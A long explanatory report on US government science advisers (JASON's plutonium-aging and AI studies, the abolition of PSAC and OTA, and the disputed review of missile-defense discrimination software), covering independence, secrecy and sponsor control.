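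In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore used old test data, laboratory experiments and computer models to estimate how long pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, would last. JASON reviewed the work and concluded that most pit types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest. That made it harder to argue that the United States urgently needed a new pit factory.

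The second report helped the case for restarting pit production. A Senate committee had directed NNSA to commission a new assessment, but the job was too big for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to begin with a short letter. JASON sent it in November 2019, and NNSA (2020) passed it to Congress the following April. JASON saw no "impending issues" for the stockpile, but it warned that the computer models might not hold for very old pits and complained that the laboratories had given research on aging too little priority over the past decade. It urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because rebuilding the factories and the expertise would take so long that some pits would be eighty years old by then, even if all went well. NNSA agreed with the letter, and Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging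 Slowly’* that the agency used it as part of the justification for its production plans.

Congress ordered the full study in its fiscal 2024 spending bill for energy and water. JASON finished it on March 25, 2026, with a two-page summary marked "unclassified". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the new pit program, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that NNSA sent the summary with all the findings and recommendations blacked out. The blacked-out copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) cites exemption (b)(5), which covers an agency's internal deliberations, not military secrets. NNSA released the text of the summary on August 7 but still withholds the full report.

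JASON wrote in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call present performance into question. It wanted NNSA to speed up work on a machine that will take X-ray images of plutonium in experiments too small to start a chain reaction. It also warned the laboratories about statistical studies of old data collected for other purposes, and asked for outside review before officials use the results.

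JASON's position is a little weaker than that of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), which treats the summary as proof that aging gives no reason to hurry. JASON still recommended establishing pit production, but said it "may be needed to provide options", whereas in 2019 it had asked for speed. Unlike the 2006 report, the summary gives no lifetime in years. NNSA expects to update its assessments by 2030. The change in wording still matters because the program's planned South Carolina plant alone has a provisional cost of $25 billion.

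JASON chose its own members, but that did not give it the right to publish. The two public disputes went differently partly because different people controlled the text. In 2009 the House subcommittee that had asked for the study released the summary itself. In 2026 the agency whose program was at issue had the summary, and the public could not read it for months.

### Vietnam, secrecy and a narrow membership

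The oldest criticism of JASON concerns Vietnam. In 1966 its members completed three studies on the war: one on whether bombing was cutting the enemy's supply lines, one on an electronic barrier, and one on tactical nuclear weapons. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues report in *Essentially Annihilated* that the first two strongly influenced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's view that the United States could not win.

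The barrier JASON proposed during the Vietnam War was a line of sensors that aircraft would drop across supply routes to detect the sound and vibration of trucks and marching soldiers. JASON's scientists saw it as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. The military built a version of it along the trails in Laos and used the signals to direct air strikes, which made the bombing there more efficient. When the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war, exposed JASON's role in 1971, protesters confronted members on their campuses. The members had been independent of the Pentagon when they proposed the barrier, but they had no say over how the Pentagon used it. JASON's rule that it gives technical advice and leaves policy alone does not solve this problem, because an adviser who designs a weapon system affects policy whether or not the report mentions policy.

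Secrecy makes the group hard to assess. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies, and most disappear into classified programs. Agencies have also withheld unclassified reports. Aftergood reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019) that the Department of Agriculture had refused to release one on measuring crop production, saying it was part of the department's deliberations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, also refused to release a JASON report called "Counterspace", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), where Aftergood worked.

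There is no public list of JASON's members, and few professors put JASON on their résumés. Its admirers rarely mention that this makes conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to find. The *Washington Post* could expose Dennis Blair's conflict of interest at IDA because a company's directors are public. A reporter who wondered whether a JASON member also consulted for a missile company would first have to find out who the members were. Since section 208 does not apply to JASON's members, the public depends on the host and on JASON itself to catch such ties.

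Letting members choose their own colleagues keeps a sponsor from packing the group, but members tend to choose people like themselves. The first members were friends. About a tenth of members were women in 2002, and Finkbeiner gave the same figure in 2011. By then only half were physicists, because JASON had added biologists, computer scientists and engineers, at first with some acrimony. But members still had to hold tenured posts, which shut out people who had spent their careers building things in industry. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that members were often arrogant and naive, though also smart and reliably objective.

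### 2002: DARPA picks three members

In late 2001, DARPA, which had paid for JASON's work for about forty years, told the group to admit three people. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an Internet-related company and one from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. JASON judged that none of them met its standards and refused. DARPA then cancelled the contract.

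DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, told Puzzanghera that JASON had been very valuable in the Cold War but had chosen to stay focused on physics when DARPA's needs moved toward information technology. Members replied that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in fields other than physics and that the group had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that several members said DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, would not comment, so the account of what DARPA demanded comes mainly from JASON's side.

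DARPA had a reasonable complaint, because companies were doing much of the best work in computing and a group of tenured professors would miss some of it. The problem was that DARPA named three people itself, two of them executives in an industry that sells to the government, instead of asking JASON to recruit more computer scientists or negotiating over tenure. Rush Holt, a physicist in Congress, wrote to the House defense committees that letting the Pentagon choose members would compromise the group's objectivity. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reprints the letter. The quarrel also had a political background. Puzzanghera noted that some of JASON's findings were at odds with the Bush administration on missile defense and on whether the country might need to resume nuclear tests.

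DARPA provided $1.5 million of JASON's annual budget of about $3.5 million. Losing that money nearly closed the group, because the other agencies also paid through DARPA's contract. Its counterterrorism research stalled a few months after the September 11 attacks.

JASON's friends made phone calls on its behalf. Finkbeiner reports that the office of the defense secretary sent a polite note to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which sits above DARPA, asking whether keeping JASON made sense. The research and engineering office decided that it did. On May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year, with MITRE as manager, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). The summer session went ahead, and the three candidates did not join.

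Finkbeiner saw the episode as proof of JASON's value, since a government that wants the truth should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". Refusing did take courage. But JASON could afford to lose DARPA as a sponsor only because another office in the same department was willing to fund it, and in 2019 that office's successor withdrew its support.

### 2019: one study instead of many

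Since 2002 the main contract had belonged to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. It was an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, which set the terms on which MITRE would manage JASON for five years but did not itself buy any studies. Any agency that wanted a study placed a "task order", in effect a small contract with its own price and question. An official explained this to Aftergood, adding that the reality was slightly more complicated.

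The arrangement let the Census Bureau or the CIA hire JASON without setting up a program of its own. Otherwise, each would have had to negotiate with a host, pay for a secure building, and keep several dozen professors' clearances current between studies. Few agencies would do all that for one report every few years.

The five-year contract was due to end on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had asked for bids on a replacement the previous November and planned to name the winner in mid-March. On March 28 it cancelled the competition and offered a contract for a single study. The public learned of this on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, about it at a hearing.

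Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb told Defense News that the research office's needs had changed, that it would require only one study, and that the decision made "the most economic sense". That explains why the office would order fewer studies, but not why it ended a contract under which other agencies paid for their own. The Pentagon would have saved only the overhead, which Congress later put at $3 million a year. The office of Mike Griffin, the under secretary who refused the renewal, would not discuss the decision with Aftergood. Aftergood suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

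Some people doubted that much would be lost. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, thought that cutting off scientific expertise was a problem but wanted to know who had used JASON's reports and whether policymakers could understand them. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across one JASON study in over a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". Much of JASON's work is secret, so both its doubters and its admirers can offer little more than anecdotes.

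Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, had three studies planned with JASON, on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions, and plutonium aging. So NNSA stepped in to keep JASON running, although its laboratories had quarreled with the group in 2010. On April 25 Gordon-Hagerty offered an eight-month contract from June 1, otherwise much like the old one, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The contract was worth $5 million, and Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* describes an extension of up to a year.

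JASON wrote its 2019 letter on pits under that contract, when it would have shut down without NNSA's money. In the letter, JASON urged NNSA to do what the agency already wanted. Nothing suggests that this dependence influenced the text, in which JASON also criticized the agency's laboratories, and the argument about lead time is sensible. But critics of the pit program had better grounds for suspicion than in 2006, and JASON could have avoided that suspicion only by closing.

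Congress meanwhile looked for a permanent solution. Members of both parties in both chambers wrote to the acting defense secretary on May 3. In December the annual defense authorization act directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON for help "on an ongoing basis" with matters of science, technology and national security. FAS (2019) reported that the negotiators expected an arrangement similar to the earlier contracts but run by a different office, that of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

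The order came without money, and the Pentagon requested nothing for JASON in the following budget. The House therefore added $3 million for overhead, which FAS expected to become law with the fiscal 2021 defense act. Congress had made it awkward for officials to drop the group quietly, but it had done so through an annual bill, which a later Congress can decline to repeat.

### Where JASON stands in 2026

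MITRE won the new five-year contract early in 2021, with a ceiling of $47.0 million. It was the only bidder, according to HigherGov's page on the contract, *HQ003421D0010*. By March 2026 agencies had committed about $46 million under it, or roughly $9 million a year, well over twice the 2002 budget without adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon's announcement, which Defense Daily carried, named the acquisition office as sponsor, but HigherGov lists the research and engineering office, which gave JASON up in 2019.

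The Pentagon extended the period for placing new orders from the end of March to August 27, 2026. In May it began looking for a host for the next contract, and it intended to consider only FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers (university laboratories with long-term Pentagon ties) because of "the need for unbiased research". The host would hold at least four meetings a year, keep a secure facility, and have to meet the government's conflict-of-interest rules, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

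There seems to be no public announcement of a winner. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* lists a one-year order, worth up to $7.0 million, that pays MITRE to manage JASON until February 28, 2027. But if the Pentagon has neither extended the old contract again nor signed a new one, agencies have been unable to order further studies since late August, the same kind of gap that nearly closed JASON in 2019.

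### Work on AI

JASON's main public report on military AI dates from January 2017. The Pentagon's research and engineering office requested it in 2016 and asked mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Seventeen speakers briefed the group in June and July 2016. Most were professors or government researchers, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company. All the briefings were unclassified, and the Pentagon showed JASON none of its own AI programs under development.

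JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) praised deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, but called it weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. JASON explained that a neural network approximates a function of perhaps millions of variables, and that this function is so intricate that people have little intuition for where the network will go wrong.

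Developers usually test an AI system by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training. JASON saw two weaknesses in this method. The data may not resemble the real world, and an accuracy score can hide how much worse some mistakes are than others. A target-recognition system that mistakes a truck for a tank may have the same score as one that mistakes a school bus for a tank. JASON wanted military requirements to include error rates, and wanted testers to look for failures outside the conditions the system was built for. It also told the Pentagon to plan for periodic retraining, after which the system a commander uses may no longer be the one the testers approved. Asked whether the Pentagon could verify that AI agents would do what it wanted, JASON answered that the methods were "immature".

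That advice has held up much better than JASON's advice on AGI. JASON recommended only a modest research effort on AGI, wrote that the recent breakthroughs might affect it "only modestly", and reported that most computer scientists found talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". The general-purpose models that armed forces are now adopting came out of those breakthroughs. JASON had listened mainly to academics and repeated what most of them then believed, and nobody had a commercial reason to push it toward the wrong answer.

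JASON itself found that only large organizations with big datasets and many processors could do the most advanced AI research. Those organizations were increasingly companies, and JASON's admission rules had kept company researchers out.

No later JASON study of military AI seems to be public. The 2021 contract description lists studies on space systems, sensors, cyber resilience, pulsed power, plutonium and "other technical subjects". A classified study of AI could exist, but the public and most officials who buy AI systems would not know what it found.

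## Two abolished advisers: the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment

JASON twice lost its main contract and found another sponsor each time. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no such fallback, because PSAC worked only for the President and OTA only for Congress. Vendors had little power over either, but President Nixon ended PSAC in 1973 and Congress closed OTA in 1995.

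### Scientists in the White House

President Truman set up a small science committee in 1951. After the Soviet Union launched its first two satellites in the autumn of 1957, President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). James Killian, the president of MIT, was PSAC's first head.

PSAC had about 18 members, mostly physicists and chemists from universities, who met for a couple of days a month. Panels of members and outside specialists did the detailed work. From 1962 the Office of Science and Technology (OST), a small permanent office near the President, supplied the staff. The President's science adviser usually also chaired PSAC and directed OST.

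A few members worked in industry. The physicist Richard Garwin was at IBM. Edward David, who became Nixon's science adviser in 1970, came from Bell Laboratories, whose sister company Western Electric was the main contractor for the Safeguard missile defense. But no company paid for the committee's work or chose its questions.

In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of nuclear-tipped interceptors meant to protect American missile silos. Many of the best-known scientists who opposed it had advised earlier presidents. George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser, and Jerome Wiesner had been Kennedy's. Garwin and Hans Bethe, a former member of PSAC, had attacked Safeguard's predecessor in *Scientific American* the year before. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard. Senators listened to the critics in large part because of their White House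 experience, but the White House could see their testimony as disloyal for the same reason.

### The Garwin report

The supersonic transport (SST) was a planned airliner that would fly faster than sound. The government was to pay most of its development cost, and Boeing was to build and sell it. According to *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, President Kennedy announced the project in 1963, a few days after a review committee reported and just after Pan American had taken options on six of the rival Anglo-French Concordes.

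In 1969 Nixon asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment" of the SST. DuBridge gathered a panel led by Garwin, a PSAC member. The panel advised the government to stop paying for the aircraft, but Nixon decided to go ahead. Garwin testified against the SST in Congress in 1970, while still on the committee, but the White House kept the panel's report secret. Representative Henry Reuss asked for the report for months, but DuBridge and John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, refused because it contained opinions and recommendations for the President. Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, and another citizen then sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

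The trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that OST was part of the President's staff, which the Act did not cover. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *Soucie v. David* on April 13, 1971. The court reasoned that an office that only advised the President might count as staff, but OST also evaluated federal research programs, which it had taken over from the National Science Foundation. Congress had accepted the new office in 1962 partly because the President's science adviser had been "unavailable for questioning" by its committees. The court concluded that OST was an agency and that the report belonged to its records even though the President had requested it.

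The judges sent the case back to the trial judge without ordering OST to publish the report. The trial judge could read it privately and remove whatever the Act exempted. The government could withhold advice and opinions, but it had to release any facts that could be separated from them. It could also withhold trade secrets. Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but stressed the case for secrecy. He wrote that officials who fear exposure give less frank advice, and that the President, not the adviser, answers to the public for the decision.

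The court's distinction between fact and advice is sensible, but it protects advice less than it seems to. A finding that an airliner will be too loud for the airports it must use is a fact, and anyone who reads it can guess what the panel recommended. The ruling also came too late to help Congress, which had cut off money for the SST in March. The administration released the report that summer, which ended the case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

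Congress had therefore voted with Garwin's testimony but without the report. If he had stayed silent, the administration could have kept telling Congress that experts had reviewed the SST without disclosing their conclusions. But his testimony also gave presidents a reason to keep scientists like him off the next panel.

### Why Nixon ended the committee

After winning re-election in November 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations that PSAC's members had offered as a formality and appointed no replacements. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan that abolished OST and gave its duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. Kennedy had moved those duties from the Foundation to OST in 1962, arguing that the Foundation could not properly evaluate agencies of its own rank.

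Many scientists blamed PSAC's abolition on the quarrels over Safeguard and the SST. The timing fits only loosely, since Nixon acted more than three years after the Safeguard vote and nearly two after Congress stopped the SST. There are other explanations. The January plan also abolished other offices around the President to shrink the White House. The Pentagon and the National Security Council had built up their own technical staffs since 1957, so the President needed PSAC less. The Vietnam War had also damaged relations between the White House and the universities.

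The reorganization can explain why OST disappeared when it did, but it explains PSAC's end much less well, because a committee of part-time members costs little and Nixon could have kept it with a new science adviser. The public disputes probably contributed to PSAC's end by leaving it without a defender in the White House when the cuts came.

Congress created a new White House science office by statute in 1976, and President George H. W. Bush set up a new advisory council by executive order in 1990. Later presidents have renewed the council, sometimes with changes, but each one decides whether to have it and who sits on it.

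### Congress builds its own adviser

Members of Congress had complained for years that they had to rely on the executive branch's own experts to judge its projects. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often got their advice on a program from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The fight over the supersonic transport (SST) made the complaint harder to ignore. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) concludes that the most important reason Congress created OTA in October 1972 was that it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch.

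The main risk for an adviser to Congress was that the majority party would capture it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the protections in the law. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber, governed the office. The chair alternated between House and Senate. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could remove the director early. The director and deputy could not hold another job or any post at an organization that did business with OTA. Federal agencies had to supply information OTA requested, and the board could issue subpoenas.

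OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and the office also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 publications in all.

OTA could begin a full assessment only at the request of a committee chair, its board, or its director in consultation with the board. This limited it to questions that somebody in Congress wanted answered, though the limit was looser in practice. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the most detailed account of OTA's methods. It reports that staff suggested topics to congressional aides, who then "requested" them. A full report took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

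For each major report, OTA convened a panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times, and its members and up to 100 other reviewers criticized the drafts. But the panelists did not sign the report, and OTA's project team decided which criticisms to accept. Vendors on a panel could therefore argue their case but not veto a finding, and OTA did not have to weaken its findings to reach consensus. A panelist who thought the report was wrong had no right to a printed dissent. The reports set out options for Congress instead of recommending one, so that members of either party could use them.

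### The Carter paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research on a defense that would make the country safe from nuclear missiles. The resulting program was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT and former OTA employee who later became Secretary of Defense, to study it. Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish the study in time for their hearings in April 1984.

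In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that would destroy missiles from space in the "boost phase", while their engines were still burning. After that phase, one missile turns into many warheads and perhaps many decoys. The boost phase lasts about three minutes for the American MX missile and five for the Soviet SS-18. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would burn out at 80 to 90 kilometers, where the atmosphere blocks some of the beams. The Soviet Union could thus have weakened the defense by changing its missiles, and it would still have had bombers and cruise missiles.

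Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that neither the public nor national policy should count on it. Carter left open more modest aims, such as protecting missile silos, but thought that judging them required views about nuclear strategy as well as technical knowledge.

On June 4 William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon alleged "numerous errors" and "false conclusions" and had detailed critiques from its own study team and from Los Alamos. John Gibbons, OTA's director, sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three reviewers: Charles Townes, the physicist who had helped bring JASON to IDA; William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA let it stand.

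Warner objected that the reviewers were all "unsympathetic to strategic defense" but gave evidence only for Townes, who had opposed the program in public. A better objection is that Carter thanks Kent by name, among several dozen people, for help with the research. The reviewers also gave their verdicts in telephone interviews, so outsiders could not compare their reasoning with the Pentagon's critiques. Gibbons's decision was probably right. In 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, OTA concluded after almost two years of study that the planned system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, mainly because of its software.

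The paper was more open to criticism over procedure. OTA classed it as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval, but newspapers and politicians treated it as OTA's official verdict. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend on a topic without asking the board. Board members received it on a Monday, and Pressler released it the next day. When Republicans complained, OTA could not reply that Republicans on its board had approved the paper.

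The paper also caused a dispute over secrecy. Carter had seen classified work, including a briefing on a nuclear-powered X-ray laser, but wrote that well-known physics was enough to explain the subject. An Army official who read the draft warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to two other offices. According to Warner, OTA published the paper without asking either office for clearance. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. OTA's advisory council told Gibbons that it was unhappy with the paper, and OTA began drafting a clearance procedure with the Pentagon.

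Warner also complained that, by his count, the panel for OTA's next study had about four critics of missile defense for every supporter. That looks lopsided if a panel should mirror the political debate, but it may have been fair if most independent physicists doubted the program. This complaint is harder to settle because OTA's law did not say which kind of balance Congress wanted.

### The 1995 closure

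Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, warned in March 1984 that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. The office lasted eleven more years. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election, and Center for Study of Responsive Law's *What is the OTA?* describes the closure as part of a wave of cuts to Congress's own offices under the new House Speaker, Newt Gingrich. The House did not appoint its six members to OTA's board that year, so only the Senate members oversaw the office until it closed.

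Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, said OTA had "done a good job" but duplicated other agencies. He thought the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the National Academy of Sciences could do any work still needed. Other critics said that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had voted, or that it served only the few members on its board. Some Republicans thought it was biased and usually cited the Carter paper as an example.

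Defenders replied that GAO employed auditors and the Research Service answered members' daily questions, so neither could take on two-year technical studies. The American Physical Society's *APS President's Letter Regarding the OTA* (1995) urged Packard to keep the office. Some Republicans, including Henry Hyde, wanted to save its work by moving a smaller staff into the Research Service for about $15 million a year instead of $22 million. The House adopted a transfer, but the Senate committee feared it would harm the Research Service, and the final law left out the transfer. Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that House and Senate negotiators agreed on July 27 to close the office.

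The criticism that OTA was slow was fair, since even its supporters made it. The claim that it duplicated other work looks weaker in hindsight. Congress began asking GAO for technology assessments in 2002, and by the end of 2019 GAO had completed 16, about as many as OTA had once finished in a year. The Carter paper does not by itself explain the closure, because Congress kept funding OTA when Republicans controlled the Senate in the mid-1980s. But it helped give OTA a partisan reputation, and after operating under a mostly Democratic Congress, the office needed Republican support in 1995.

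Without having to refute any advice, Nixon could end the President's Science Advisory Committee by leaving its seats empty, and Congress could end OTA by leaving it out of the annual budget. The equal party split on OTA's board protected its studies fairly well from either party, but a simple majority in each chamber controlled its funding.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed OTA's law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. Rush Holt, the physicist who had defended JASON in 2002, asked for $2.5 million for a restart and hoped the budget would grow to $35 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010). Bill Foster, another physicist in the House, tried to revive it in December 2015 with a letter that two Republicans signed, according to *Another Physicist Congressman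 Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016). In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final act included no money for it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

Congress has focused on GAO instead. GAO opened a science and technology office in 2019 with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The office depends on GAO's budget, which House appropriators backed cutting by 49 percent in June 2025, according to *OTA*, a page from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for OTA's return.

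Two draft bills from July 2026 would strengthen Congress's technical advice without reviving OTA. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill to write the GAO office into law and fund it. The same commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser for Congress, as a 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended. A statute would make the GAO office harder to abolish outright but would not guarantee its funding, since OTA's statute is still in force and OTA has had no money since 1996.

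## Missile defense: who checked the contractors' results

A long-range missile can release balloons along with its warhead. In space there is no air to slow them, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The interceptor's "kill vehicle", the part that rams the target, has to identify the warhead among them, a problem engineers call discrimination. Carter's 1984 paper for OTA dealt with weapons that would strike earlier, while a missile's engines were still burning, but the system the Pentagon was developing in the 1990s had to solve this problem. Most of the early evidence that it could pick out the warhead came from the companies that built it.

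### A sensor test and a fired engineer

Rockwell, parts of which joined Boeing in December 1996, was competing with Hughes, later part of Raytheon, to build the kill vehicle. Rockwell hired TRW, which had once directed the Air Force's missile contractors, to write the discrimination software. An infrared sensor measures the heat from each object. The software extracts a few characteristics, or "features", from each signal and compares them with reference data, predictions of how a warhead and each kind of decoy should look. It then ranks the objects by how likely each is to be the warhead.

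TRW hired Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer, in September 1995. She tested a planned addition to the software called the Extended Kalman Filter, a mathematical method for extracting further features from a noisy signal. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter could not extract those features, and demanded that the company inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. She later added to the suit an accusation that TRW had misreported what its main software did in a 1997 flight test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), requested by two sponsors of the Act's 1986 amendments, gives the fullest public account of the case.

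In the test on June 24, 1997, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. The test did not include an interception, and the software ran on the ground afterward. The sensor's cooling system failed to reach the intended temperature, and its power supply produced so much electrical noise that false alarms were more than 200 times Boeing's limit. A Boeing engineer had to track the objects by hand. In August, the contractors reported that the software had picked out the warhead, and they called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent".

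In April 1998, after questions from the project office and Pentagon criminal investigators, the contractors stated in writing that the software's success was based on about one-third of the signals the sensor had collected. Officials told GAO that they had heard this in meetings the previous August, but neither they nor the contractors could produce any record of it.

### How leaving out data improves a score

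Suppose a sensor watches a warhead and a decoy for 60 seconds, and once a second the software guesses which is the warhead. For 20 seconds the signal is clean and the software is right 19 times. For the other 40 seconds the signal is noisy and it is right 20 times, no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy over the full 60 seconds is 39 out of 60, or 65 percent, but an engineer who counts only the clean seconds can truthfully report 95 percent.

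Dropping the noisy seconds of data may be reasonable, for instance if a faulty cooler caused the noise and the next sensor will have a working one. But the engineer should decide which seconds to drop before seeing how the software performs on them, and should tell the reader that they were dropped. TRW had a technical reason for dropping the early part of the flight. The sensor's temperature was fluctuating, signals disappeared, and each gap would have made the software restart.

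The end of the flight matters more, because an interceptor makes its final choice as it closes in. Suppose that after 17 seconds of good data the software assigns a 70 percent probability to the real warhead and 30 percent to one decoy, and that two percentage points then shift from the warhead to the decoy every second. At 24 seconds the warhead still leads by 56 to 44, but at 28 seconds the decoy leads by 52 to 48. An analysis that stops at 17 or 24 seconds would record a success.

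Those percentages are invented, but the lengths of time come from the real dispute. In a report for the Pentagon, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, Godfrey (2007) explains that reviewers analyzed 17 seconds. An analysis for his investigation found about 7 more seconds of useful data, in which the software still ranked the warhead first, though one decoy's probability rose sharply toward the end. Some critics believed that as many as 11 more seconds were usable and that a decoy would eventually have won. Boeing told GAO that the last signals were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen in a real interception. GAO could not confirm that the contractors had included every unblurred signal, or tell what the software would have chosen if they had.

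### Two reviews that relied on the contractors' data

The Justice Department asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to examine Schwartz's charges so that it could decide whether to join her suit. The missile defense office first got an assessment from Nichols Research, a company it already paid to help oversee the kill vehicle contracts. Nichols ran TRW's software through 48 simulated attacks, and the software met the requirement in 45. But the simulated decoys were simple, and Nichols had told the software in advance exactly what each object would look like. Nichols never ran the software on the signals from the flight. The company blamed limited resources, although its engineers told GAO that the job would have taken two weeks once they had all the information.

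The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so in 1998 the office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing arrangement for borrowing scientists from federally funded research and development centers. The team's director chose three centers. Aerospace supplied one scientist, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Lawrence Livermore supplied two each. Program officials decided that the centers' legal duty to be objective was enough to guarantee an independent review.

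None of the five worked for TRW or Boeing, but they relied on those companies' data. They wrote their own version of the key parts of the software and ran it on the one-third of the signals that Boeing and then TRW had processed. They built their reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. If TRW had made a mistake in processing the signals or simulating the objects, the team's software would have repeated it and produced results that matched TRW's. One member defended the use of the companies' data to GAO by pointing out that Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data.

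In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, though it was fragile and could fail if an enemy's decoys did not behave as expected. GAO concluded that neither this review nor the one by Nichols had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim.

The office's instructions help explain why the team did not go further. The office first asked for a report in one to two months, using available data, although the work took about eight. Godfrey quotes the missile defense director at the time, who wrote that the review was narrowly defined "to provide confidence" to the program manager that the software would perform as required. A sponsor with that aim is unlikely to pay reviewers to reprocess the raw signals from scratch.

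Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the five reviewers were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program, and that a review panel should include both supporters and critics. The official who had ordered the review answered that he wanted people who already understood the subject. That helps when time is short, but few people know missile defense well, and the same office had been using the team since 1988.

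The Justice Department relied mainly on the two reviews when it declined to join the suit in March 1999. Its lawyers also had a letter in which the Army command that managed the contract said that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". A test that went badly would therefore not have made TRW's bills false. The lead investigator, who still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software, recommended a second independent team. The missile defense director refused, saying the matter had been studied enough.

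The investigators were lawyers who relied on Schwartz for technical advice, and she stood to receive part of any money the government recovered. Godfrey recommended that in future such investigators get help from experts with no stake in the result.

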